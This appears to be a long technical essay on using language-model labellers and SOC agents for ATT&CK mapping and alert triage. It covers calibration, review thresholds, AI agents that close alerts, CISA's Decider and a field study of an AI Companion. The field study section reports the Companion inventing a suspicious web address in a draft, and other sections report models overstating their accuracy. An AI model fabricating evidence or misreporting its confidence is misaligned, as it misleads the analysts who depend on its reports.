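Asking a language model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence calculated from the probabilities of their answers. A model can also become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, now an old model, raised its F1 score for extracting attack methods from threat reports (0.62 to 0.67) but roughly doubled its expected calibration error (0.13 to 0.27).

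A similarity score is even less like a probability. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that keeps an ATT&CK technique if its description is similar enough to an attack step. Nearly every step passed the cut-off of 0.3, but a panel judged about 29% of the resulting labels correct. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 would have removed only about 5% of the labels.

A team can estimate the chance of error by grouping the suggestions from its local test by score and counting how many in each group were right. If 60% of the suggestions scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right, the cost rule should use a 40% chance of error for that range. The team should do this separately for threat reports, CVEs and logs, because the same score may correspond to a different chance of error in each.

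### Reviewing below a threshold

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *When to Trust the Map* how many labels a threshold can safely exempt from review. For each vehicle-related CVE, GPT-5.2 proposed labels several times, using techniques from the Automotive Threat Matrix, a catalogue similar to ATT&CK. A separate call to the same model compared each label with evidence from the CVE, and a small statistical model combined the results into a calibrated score.

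They tested three thresholds for automatic acceptance on 185 proposed labels:

| Threshold | Accepted automatically | Right | Sent to review | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 49 | 43 (88%) | 129 | 30 (23%) |
| 0.38 | 83 | 60 (72%) | 95 | 13 (14%) |
| 0.21 | 125 | 67 (54%) | 53 | 6 (11%) |

The system held back another seven labels with very low scores, all of them wrong.

The score clearly helps, since only 39% of all proposed labels were right. But even at the strictest threshold, 12% of the automatically accepted labels were wrong. With the invented figures from the earlier example, reviewing the accepted labels too would save time overall if each wrong label wasted more than about 22 minutes. The experts also assigned 25 labels that the system never proposed, so reviewers would not see those at any threshold. Heo and colleagues did not test how well analysts handle the review queue.

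This policy also misses errors the model makes with confidence. In a separate test, Betthauser and colleagues used their model to judge whether sessions from an unfamiliar logging system were normal. It rated 2,105 abnormal sessions at least 90% likely to be normal. After temperature scaling, 1,912 of them were still above 90%. An analyst who reviewed only uncertain verdicts would have seen none of those sessions.

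The threshold should depend on costs as well as scores. In January 2026, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, proposed escalating an alert when its calibrated chance of being an attack is at least:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. They compared this rule with two others on a public set of network traffic. One of their two classifiers gave these results:

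| Decision rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate at a raw score of 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Escalate at a raw score of 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at a calibrated score of 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three rules as three ways of showing confidence to analysts, but this was a simulation and no analyst took part. The 0.7 rule is their assumption about how people would react to raw scores. The last rule changes both the calibration and the threshold, so much of the improvement may come from escalating more alerts. They also added a safeguard that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, but it can't change a decision, because all those alerts are already above the 0.091 threshold.

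The human study is only a plan. It would have 25 students and 15 practitioners sort the same alerts with three different displays. The work makes a good argument for low thresholds when misses do serious harm, but until somebody runs the study, it provides no evidence about how analysts respond to confidence scores.

The threshold for sending an alert to a reviewer can be lower than the 9.1% threshold for escalating it automatically, because the reviewer will filter out most of the false alarms. If a missed attack uses up 100 minutes and a false alarm ten, a one-minute review saves time on average once the chance of an attack is above about 4.3%. This assumes the reviewer escalates 54% of attacks and 14% of false alarms, the rates from the trial.

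### Letting the labeller abstain

A labeller can also decline to label an item and leave it to an analyst. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, tested a method that limits how often a labeller gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained:

1. Take 200 alerts with known techniques and record the score that the labeller gives to each right answer.
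2. Set a cut-off that about 95% of the right answers pass.
3. For a new alert, find every technique that passes the cut-off. If there is exactly one, accept it automatically. Otherwise, send the alert to an analyst.

If new alerts resemble the original 200, no more than 5% of alerts should automatically get a wrong label. Li tried this with six language models on three datasets and met the target in 16 of 18 combinations. On average, the labellers correctly labelled 83% of alerts without help.

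That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, as Li explains, because a labeller that always abstains also meets it. In one dataset, the model Gemma-2 9B gave wrong labels to 3.6% of the alerts, well below the limit, but it gave right labels to only 6.3%. It had therefore labelled about one alert in ten, and more than a third of those labels were wrong. A team should ask what share of items the labeller handles and what share of those it gets wrong.

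Li's test had only four possible techniques. With 706 possible labels, several would probably pass the cut-off at the same time much more often, and the labeller would abstain more.

Some teams may prefer to let a language model decide when to escalate to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that eight models had very different thresholds for escalating. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, tended to escalate unless its chance of being right was above about 92%. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Switching models could therefore change the analysts' workload and the number of unreviewed mistakes, even if the prompt stays the same.

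### When an agent closes alerts itself

An AI agent can search a SOC's records before it decides whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. No one then reviews the alerts it closes. In October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues) tested this arrangement on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity. An attack had caused 225 of them. The paper compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

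Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. ReAct, a design that chooses each search after seeing the results of the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing suspicious happened, or that the agent searched the wrong account or hour.

Across the five designs, agents closed alerts 1,148 times without finding any records. The alert was benign in 937 of those cases, or 81.6%. Of all the alerts, 82.0% were benign, so closing an alert after empty searches was no more accurate than closing one at random.

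Two of the designs had the agent check its own verdict, which made the results worse. In one, the agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. In the other, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a new agent, AIDA, which divides the work among three roles:

1. The Strategist searches for evidence and commits to a verdict. It treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence unless there is other support for a benign explanation.
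2. The Adversary sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and challenges the verdict.
3. The Judge makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. To close an alert, it needs either evidence of harmless activity or a sufficiently complete search.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, including only about a dozen false alarms. A perfect agent would have sent 18.0%. The earlier designs sent between 8.5% and 14.0%, but they reduced analysts' workload only by missing attacks.

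The debate between the roles doesn't explain the drop in misses. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them false alarms, and never reversed a benign verdict, so the Strategist alone had already reduced the misses to seven. The drop probably came from more careful searching and the different treatment of empty results. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone missed the same share of attacks as the full system and processed less than a fifth as much text, but it raised more false alarms.

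The main test was also easier than the 3.1% suggests. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same four days, which may have helped it. On a second recording with a different attack, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, an encouraging result from a small sample.

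No analysts took part, so the 18.4% is a count of alerts, not of the time needed to investigate them. The finding on empty searches is also useful for technique labels. A labeller that finds no matching passage or technique should record that its search failed, so that an analyst doesn't mistake the missing result for evidence that the attacker never used the technique.

### Accepting automatically and auditing

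A team that accepts suggestions without review can still audit some of them afterwards and correct the errors it finds. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents methods for choosing which decisions to audit. They aim to check as few as possible while leaving no more than a set share of errors uncorrected. The guarantee that they stay within this limit assumes that the auditor is always right. If auditors catch only 54% of errors, 46% will remain even if they check every decision, so no method of choosing could meet a limit of 10%.

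The choice of which items to review can still greatly affect how many errors get corrected. *PairAudit* (2026) tested another selection method on network intrusion data. In one test, the method corrected an average of 328 errors, compared with 225 for the baseline with the same number of reviews.

A team that audits only the items most likely to be wrong can't tell how common errors are overall. For that, it also needs to review a random sample, which must be larger to detect rarer errors. The sample should include high-scoring suggestions and passages for which the labeller proposed nothing, since a threshold would keep reviewers from seeing either.

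## Checking a proposed label against the evidence

An analyst who reviews a suggestion can easily start from the proposed technique and look for reasons to accept it. It is safer to work out what the attacker did first and look at the label afterwards:

1. Find the exact words or log entry behind the label, and read what surrounds them.
2. State in plain words what the attacker did, without using the technique's name.
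3. Identify what the attacker wanted to achieve with that action.
4. Compare MITRE's definition of the proposed technique with the definitions of its nearest rivals.
5. Choose a sub-technique only if the evidence supports the extra detail.
6. Look for techniques that the labeller missed.
7. Write down any remaining doubt and what would settle it.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the order of the questions in Decider, a tool from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

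### CISA's Decider

CISA (2023) released Decider as a companion to its June 2021 guide to ATT&CK mapping. Between the two releases, the agency found that mappings involve many details that are "important to get right and easy to get wrong".

Decider is a web application that guides an analyst through the catalogue with a series of questions. The first is "What is the adversary trying to do?" If the analyst answers that the attacker is trying to gain an initial foothold, which corresponds to the tactic Initial Access, the next question is how the attacker tried to gain it. The questions continue until the analyst reaches a sub-technique, or a technique if no sub-technique fits.

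At the end, Decider shows the analyst MITRE's description of the technique, a list of similar techniques and a list of labels people might choose by mistake. The analyst can save the label with a note about the evidence. According to the description CISA published with the code, Decider also suggests other techniques that may have occurred.

Decider therefore helps with every step except the first two. An analyst who has misread the sentence will still reach the wrong technique, even after answering the questions carefully.

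CISA designed the questions for people who don't have a label yet. An analyst who already has a suggestion may type it into Decider's search box, which opens the technique and skips the questions. To use Decider as a check, the analyst should answer the questions first and then see whether they lead to the labeller's technique. CISA presents the tool as a way to map more quickly and accurately, but its fact sheet reports no test of the tool's speed or accuracy.

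The tool is also out of date. In 2023 it worked with versions 11 and 12 of ATT&CK, and CISA later added instructions for installing version 13, but MITRE released version 20 in October 2026. The tool's questions can lead an analyst to Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has since split in two, so the final comparison should use the current definitions on MITRE's site.

Each organisation has to host Decider itself, but can then edit the questions and the list of likely mistakes. A team could add its own rules there, such as giving T1547.001 precedence over T1112 when malware writes itself to the Run key.

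### One sentence, three possible techniques

Suppose a threat report contains this sentence: "Before disconnecting from the file server, the attackers deleted several files." The labeller proposes T1485, Data Destruction. This looks reasonable, since files are data and the attackers deleted them.

In plain words, the attackers removed some files from a server shortly before they left. An analyst who wrote "the attackers destroyed data" would already have accepted the label. Whether the label fits depends on which files the attackers deleted and why, and the plain description includes neither.

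MITRE's *Data Destruction* covers attackers who destroy data to make systems or services unavailable. MITRE says they are likely to overwrite the data to prevent recovery. Ordinary commands such as del and rm often remove only the pointer to a file and leave its contents on the disk.

The closest alternative label is T1070.004, MITRE's *File Deletion*, which covers attackers who remove malware, tools or other files they brought with them, to leave fewer traces. The command may be identical, but the attackers are hiding their own activity rather than depriving the victim of anything.

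If the files were backups, a third candidate is T1490, MITRE's *Inhibit System Recovery* (2019), which includes deleting backups and snapshots that the victim would need for recovery. One of its examples is the Polish campaign, in which the attackers deleted Volume Shadow Copies, the snapshots Windows keeps of earlier versions of files.

The analyst therefore has to look for details elsewhere in the report:

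| What the rest of the report adds | Best label | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers had brought the files with them | T1070.004, File Deletion | Stealth |
| The files were the company's own, and the attackers overwrote them | T1485, Data Destruction | Impact |
| The files were backups | T1490, Inhibit System Recovery | Impact |
| Nothing | No technique label yet | Unknown |

Suppose the report says, two paragraphs earlier, that the attackers copied a password-dumping tool and two scripts to the same server. File Deletion is then the best label, because it fits attackers cleaning up after themselves, whereas the labeller's suggestion implies sabotage. The clean-up is still an inference, because the report never states that the deleted files were the same three, but it fits the timing and the number of files.

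Some cases remain borderline even with more context. If the attackers used del on the company's own documents, the files might be recoverable. Data Destruction could still apply, because MITRE describes overwriting as likely but not necessary. A team that often sees such cases should write a rule for labeling them.

The goal in step 3 is that of the individual action, which can differ from the goal of the whole attack. The malware HermeticWiper destroys data, but MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2017) lists it as an example because it also deletes Registry keys to hide malicious services. An analyst who knows that an attack ended in sabotage may wrongly assume that every earlier deletion was also sabotage.

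Indicator Removal, T1070, is the parent of File Deletion. The sub-technique is justified here because the sentence mentions files. If the report said only that the attackers "removed traces of their activity", the analyst should choose the parent. For example, MITRE gives the parent label to the malware EVILNUM, whose DeleteLeftovers function removes certain artifacts of the attack.

The surrounding text may also support labels that the labeller missed. Copying the tool and scripts to the server is Ingress Tool Transfer, T1105, which MITRE mentions in its definition of File Deletion. But a password-dumping tool on the server doesn't show that anybody ran it, so the analyst shouldn't add OS Credential Dumping unless the report describes its use. Similarly, Decider's suggestions of other techniques are good reasons to search the report again, but they aren't evidence that the attacker used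 those techniques.

The analyst could then record T1070.004 with the note "The files were probably the tools copied to the server earlier, but the report doesn't name them. File names from the server's logs would show whether they were." Another analyst can then check that one point without repeating the rest of the work.

If the report contained no other details about the files, a broader label wouldn't help. File Deletion and Data Destruction belong to different tactics, so even the tactic would be a guess. The analyst should leave the sentence unlabelled and note both techniques as candidates.

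### A field study of 108 tickets

It is hard to know how carefully analysts check suggestions in ordinary work, because experiments change the conditions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary conditions, drawing on 14 months in the SOC of a large US university. Two PhD students worked there as Tier 1 analysts and built an AI "Companion" for the team. It investigated tickets, the records that analysts open and close for each alert, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It didn't propose ATT&CK labels.

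The Companion ran language models on the SOC's own hardware, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters. It could search logs, look up internet addresses in threat databases and find out who owned a device, but it couldn't change anything. Analysts could read every step and rewrite the model's instructions.

Other analysts used the Companion during the last four months. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the final reports for 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%), kept its verdict in 72 (67%), and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%).

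Analysts therefore seem to have treated the evidence and the conclusion separately. In the 34 tickets where they removed the recommended action, they still kept most of the text. Even the 67% and 69% are higher than they would be without the easy cases, though. The published counts imply this split:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Verdict kept | Recommendation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 38 |
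| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 20 |

Drafts with a benign verdict recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to remove. In the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the verdict in 34 and the recommendation in 36, about half in each case.

The first row, which shows that analysts accepted every benign verdict, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the verdicts that misled people were false "not malicious" ones. All 38 verdicts at the university may have been right. But if the Companion cleared a real attack, the analyst cleared it too, and the study could not have detected the mistake.

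In the seven outright conflicts, the Companion labelled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues considered only one a clear error by the Companion. The other six were matters of judgement. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked traffic that matched a malicious pattern, and the sender's address had a clean reputation.

### The deleted uncertainty

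On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen of these alerts were for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels to control machines, but students also use them to reach their own projects.

Banstola and colleagues explain that the analysts knew tunnels are common on a university network, information the Companion lacked. This is a fair explanation for most of the 15 tickets. It also means the figure of 26 partly reflects one judgement repeated many times.

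However, knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't show that a particular one is. The example alert in the paper includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. If an analyst closes the alert because tunnels are common, the report should give that reason, because someone who reads only "benign" can't tell whether anybody checked. For example, the analyst could write "Probably a student's tunnel; we did not contact the owner", which records both the likely explanation and the remaining doubt.

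An analyst may choose the technique label File Deletion because they know that a certain attacker nearly always deletes its tools before leaving. This knowledge is useful, but the analyst's note should distinguish it from what the report describes.

### What the screenshots changed

The first version of the Companion presented its search results as text. The analysts were reluctant to use these results even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. In their own reports, the analysts always attached screenshots of the pages they had consulted.

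Banstola and colleagues therefore had the Companion open the web page behind each search and attach a screenshot. The language model handled only text, so although it could invent a search result in writing, it couldn't fake a screenshot of the page.

Analysts used the Companion much more after the change. They worked 105 tickets with it, compared with three in the four weeks before. By the last four weeks, they were using it for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

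Banstola and colleagues also scored how similar the text of the drafts was to that of the final reports. The median score rose from 50.0% before the screenshots to 96.7% afterwards. That seems like a very large increase, especially since even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch typically scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and devices.

But the earlier median comes from only three tickets. The published figures imply that analysts largely rewrote two of those drafts and kept one almost whole. After the change, 55% of drafts scored at least 95%. If the rate had also been 55% before the change, a sample of three tickets would include at most one such draft about 42% of the time. Banstola and colleagues rightly call the comparison descriptive.

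Other changes may also explain the high scores. Analysts wrote their own instructions for the Companion, which let them choose the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. The median score was 98.2% for the 55 tickets with these instructions and 69.8% for the 38 with the original ones. At least 35 of those 38 came after screenshots were added, so screenshots alone didn't lead analysts to keep nearly all the text.

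The rise in use is better evidence that the screenshots mattered, although analysts were also getting used to a new tool. They may have valued the convenience as much as the proof, because they needed screenshots for their reports anyway and the Companion now collected them.

### Easy to verify or merely reassuring

Evidence is easy to verify if an analyst can use it to check the claim without redoing the whole investigation. It is merely reassuring if it makes the claim look sound but would be much the same if the claim were false. Whether a screenshot is easy to verify or merely reassuring depends on the claim.

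The Companion's one clear error among the conflicting verdicts is a good example. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their own internet address. This raised an alert because some password-stealing malware uses such sites. For background, the alert linked to a page about one malware sample on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The Companion looked up the sample, and its draft treated the malware as though it had been found on the computer, although nothing connected the two.

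A screenshot of that VirusTotal page would have been genuine proof that the sample was malicious. An analyst could have verified this in seconds and still reached the wrong verdict, because the verdict depended on whether the file had ever been on the computer. The first step of the check would have caught the mistake, since the text supporting the claim came from the alert's background links, not from a record of what the computer did.

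In another ticket, the Companion's draft cited a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The model had made it up in the same format as the addresses such alerts normally contain. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. The researchers found no other invented evidence in the 108 tickets. Even so, the case shows a drawback of designing drafts to look like an analyst's own work, which makes them quicker to read but also makes false statements in them look familiar.

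An analyst can quickly compare a quotation from the report with MITRE's definition of a technique, but a match can be reassuring without showing that the label is right. "Deleted several files" looks convincing next to the definition of Data Destruction. It looks much less convincing when the definition of File Deletion is also on the screen, because the analyst then sees that the label depends on whose files they were. A labeller should therefore show at least one rival label and the fact that would decide between them.

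An explanation can also work as intended and still not help. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a tool that explained an AI system's output to security analysts. The analysts made little use of it, and it didn't make them more accurate.

### Why high reuse doesn't mean high accuracy

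Banstola and colleagues say their observations "seem to alleviate" the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts did some checking. They changed verdicts and, on 12 tickets, filled in details that the Companion's searches had failed to find. But the study can't show how many errors they missed, because nobody independently worked out the right answer for each ticket.

Without those answers, we can't tell whether a report that keeps 98% of a draft reflects a correct draft that the analyst checked or a wrong one that the analyst accepted without checking. Low reuse is just as ambiguous, since an analyst can rewrite a correct draft or replace it with a mistake. The two researchers who compared the drafts with the final reports agreed almost perfectly on what analysts had done with the drafts, but they weren't judging whether the verdicts were correct.

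SOC managers gave only experienced analysts access to the Companion, partly to reduce the risk of missed errors. Those analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. Beginners who had to use it on every alert might check less or face harder cases. The researchers had also built the Companion and worked beside the analysts, which may have made the analysts more willing to try it.

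The time savings are uncertain for similar reasons. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30 to 50%, but nobody had timed the same work without the Companion. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than the analyst's own estimate of 8 for a routine ticket but within the 20 to 30 estimated for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so the real savings could be larger, but they could also be smaller if the analysts chose easy tickets.

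By the end, one analyst reported never working tickets without the Companion. That could reflect well-earned trust, but over-reliance would start the same way. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 people who work in SOCs said their concerns had shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying too much on language models.

The most direct way to settle the question would be to have other analysts investigate a random sample of the same tickets without seeing the Companion's drafts. Banstola and colleagues suggest something similar for future work. The sample should include benign verdicts, since those were the ones nobody overturned.

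### What analysts ask for when free to choose

Analysts at the university received a verdict with every draft, whether or not they wanted one. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts request when they can ask for anything. It classifies 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024.

The most common use, at 31% of queries, was understanding or writing commands. A typical question was what a command does. Another 22% were requests to write or edit text, and 11% concerned code and scripts. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

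About 41% of the interactions were a single question, and three quarters of the longer ones had only two or three. Singh and colleagues found the same ranking of the main tasks after excluding one analyst who sent about 600 queries.

They conclude that analysts prefer evidence and context to recommendations. This fits the university study, where analysts kept the Companion's text more often than its judgements. But at least part of the 4% has a simpler explanation. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's security systems, and the analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it was in a poor position to judge whether an alert was malicious. The analysts presumably knew that.

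The 4% also understates how often GPT-4 gave its opinion. When analysts asked what a command did, the answer often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what the command was for, so an analyst who wanted only an explanation could receive something close to a verdict.

As in the university study, participation was voluntary. One analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, and two others kept using it despite apparent errors. The records contain more queries from people who kept finding it useful. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether its answers were accurate or improved anyone's decisions. GPT-4 is also very old now.

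Still, the most common request matches the second step of the check, stating in plain words what the attacker did. A labeller could first explain a command piece by piece, and show its proposed technique only after the analyst had read the explanation. This would help analysts who know the catalogue well but can't read every script. Those analysts would also be the least likely to notice a mistake in the explanation, so it should link each part of the command to its official documentation.

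Singh and colleagues recommend that tools show log excerpts, commands and links to ATT&CK, and leave out verdicts. The excerpts and commands are evidence, but a link to ATT&CK is an interpretation. If a tool displays "T1485" beside the log entry for a deleted file, the analyst may mistake the label for part of the log. The tool should mark the label as a suggestion until someone has checked whose file was deleted.

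## Using labels to rank threats and find gaps in detection

The harm from a false or missing label depends on what the team uses labels for. One false label barely matters when a team counts techniques across hundreds of reports, but it can point to the wrong group when the team is trying to work out who attacked it.

### Ordering alerts and vulnerabilities

A SOC can use technique labels to decide which alerts to open first, for example by putting credential theft ahead of network scanning. For this purpose, a missed label does more harm than a false one. An alert without its label may wait at the bottom of the queue while the attacker carries on, but a falsely labeled alert usually takes an analyst only a few minutes to open and dismiss. A simple precaution is to let an unconfirmed label move an alert up the queue but never down.

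Even a correct label is only a rough guide to urgency. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found that the rules a single security product uses to raise alerts often had very different risk scores even when they shared a technique label. Lupinacci and colleagues add that closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations, so an alert about one operation may fit several labels.

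Labels on vulnerabilities have the same weakness. CVE-2021-4034 is a flaw in a Linux utility that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The security product Carbon Black labelled its rule for the flaw T1548, Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while its competitor Splunk chose T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. Both labels fit, but a team that always fixed T1068 vulnerabilities first would give this one higher priority if it used Splunk's label than if it used Carbon Black's.

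A label also describes what an attacker could do with a vulnerability, not whether anyone is doing it. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore combines counts with evidence of real attacks. It gives a technique top priority if at least ten entities in its data use that technique. The threshold drops to six if ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting the technique. Techniques linked to a vulnerability that criminals are known to have exploited for ransomware get top priority whatever their count.

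This last rule helps guard against miscounting, but it still needs a correct label to connect the vulnerability to the technique. A team should also consider which systems are affected. A flaw in an internet-facing server that holds customer records deserves attention before the same flaw in an isolated test machine.

### Counting techniques across reports

Suppose a team has 200 threat reports and wants to know which of two techniques is more common. The numbers are invented.

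| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that describe it | 40 | 30 |
| Of these, found by the labeller | 20 | 27 |
| False labels | 2 | 5 |
| Labeller's count | 22 | 32 |

Technique A is more common, but the labeller's count puts B well ahead.

The average accuracy doesn't reveal this error. For the two techniques together, precision is 47 / 54 = 87%, recall is 47 / 70 = 67% and F1 is 0.76. A second labeller could find A in 27 reports and B in 20, and add 4 and 3 false labels. It would also have 47 right labels and 7 false ones, so its precision, recall and F1 would be the same, but its counts would be 31 and 23, which is the right order. Macro-F1 is also 0.76 for both labellers. The first labeller gets the order wrong because its recall is 50% for A and 90% for B.

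Reviewing every suggestion wouldn't fix the ranking. A perfect reviewer would remove the seven false labels, but B would still lead 27 to 20.

If the team knows the labeller's precision and recall for each technique, it can correct the counts:

estimated true count = labeller's count × precision / recall

For A, this gives 22 × 0.91 / 0.50 = 40. For B, it gives 32 × 0.84 / 0.90 = 30.

Recall is hard to measure precisely enough to correct a count. Suppose the local test had ten examples of A and the labeller found five. The 95% range for its recall would run from about 19% to 81%, so the 20 correct labels could mean anything from 25 to 107 reports. Ten examples can still show that a labeller is weak on a technique.

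It is better to check a sample of the reports in the count:

1. Analysts check the 22 reports that have label A and confirm 20.
2. They read a random 60 of the other 178 reports and find A in 7. This suggests that the labeller missed about 178 × 7 / 60 = 21.
3. They add the two figures, for an estimate of 41.

They do the same for B, confirming 27 of the 32 labels. They then check 60 of the 168 unlabelled reports and find B in one, which suggests about 3 misses among the 168 and a total of about 30 reports with B.

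The order is now right, but the estimate for A has a margin of about 12 reports either way, so the team can't yet be confident that A is more common. Reading another 60 reports would cut the margin to about 6. That much reading makes sense only when the two techniques are close and the team would act differently depending on which is more common.

Technique counts can be misleading even if every label is correct, because some attacks get far more publicity than others. The collection that Haque and colleagues used has 41 reports on attacks that exploited Log4j, a widely used logging library. A technique that appeared only in those reports could outrank one that appeared in 20 separate attacks.

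Counting each campaign once solves this problem but makes false labels more harmful. If the labeller has a 50% chance of spotting a technique in any report that describes it, and five reports do, it has a 97% chance of finding the technique at least once. But if it also has a 2% chance of wrongly adding a particular technique to any report that doesn't describe it, then over 41 such reports that technique has a 56% chance of ending up on the campaign's list. Both figures assume that errors in different reports are independent, which is unlikely when reports copy each other's wording. Missed labels are therefore the main worry in a count of reports like the one above, while false labels are the main worry in a count of campaigns.

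### Charting what an organisation can detect

Many teams chart their ATT&CK coverage using the labels on their detection rules, and count a technique as covered if at least one rule has its label. A false label does more harm than a missing one because it hides a gap, so nobody writes the rule that is needed. If a label is missing, the worst likely result is that an engineer starts writing a rule and then discovers that the team already has one.

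Virkud and colleagues tested how informative such charts are. They collected the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, from October 2022. Each product covered 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Sigma, a public collection of rules that volunteers contribute to, covered 79%.

Many of the covered techniques had only weak rules. When the researchers counted only rules that the vendor rated high risk or above, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic.

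Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why, and concluded that many of these techniques are poor targets for rules. Rules for some would produce too many false alarms. Others happen where the defender can't observe them, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. A vendor could therefore reach full coverage only by adding bad rules, so full coverage is not a sensible goal.

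The researchers then looked for threats named in the rules of at least two of the commercial products. They found 37, including malware families, vulnerabilities and attacker groups. The products had no technique label in common for 19 of these threats, and their labels matched completely for only one. Of the 296 technique labels attached to the threats, the products had 37, or 12.5%, in common.

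Not all of this is disagreement about labels. The products' rules for FIN7, a criminal group, were labelled with 14 techniques in total and had none in common, but FIN7 does many things, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones.

The clearest evidence comes from rules that detect the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule T1071 (Application Layer Protocol), under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk labelled its rule T1048 (Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol). An analyst using Elastic would conclude that the attacker was controlling the computer, while an analyst using Splunk would conclude that the attacker was stealing data.

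Two products can also share a label and detect different things, because each rule detects one way of carrying out a technique. Elastic used T1048 too, but for a rule that looks for email traffic on port 26, an unusual port that one malware family uses. On a chart, that rule and Splunk's nslookup rule would both count as coverage of T1048, although neither would catch the attack the other was written for.

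MITRE staff who discussed the findings with the researchers were less worried about the inconsistent labels, and one thought the variety might even be good. Their view is reasonable if analysts use labels only to help explain an alert. But a cyber risk company told the researchers that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

This 2024 evidence covers rules from 2022, which the vendors have had years to revise. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between products. The nearest is *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of nine years of changes to the Sigma rules. The rules covered 329 techniques (a count that must include sub-techniques), but 84 of these each depended on a single rule. Nobody systematically checks the labels. For example, a rule for failed attempts to access the Windows services database is wrongly labeled T1010, Application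 Window Discovery.

A rule can also become weaker while its label stays the same. One Sigma rule alerts when a program opens LSASS, the Windows login process, in a suspicious way. In November 2021, a maintainer added taskhostw.exe, a Windows program that was causing false alarms, to the list of programs the rule ignores. The change was probably sensible, but it left a gap in detection that no coverage chart would show.

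Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers added such exceptions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. They estimate that 87% are still in place after three years. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exception when the rule was the only one for its technique. The counts come from a program that makes some mistakes (a person confirmed 83% of a sample of the additions it identified), but the imbalance is much too large for those mistakes to explain.

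Automated labellers may now add their own errors. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025), which uses language models to label detection rules, reports that the models made mistakes when technique descriptions were similar. On a chart of 191 techniques, ten false labels, each in an otherwise empty cell, would raise coverage by about five percentage points without improving detection.

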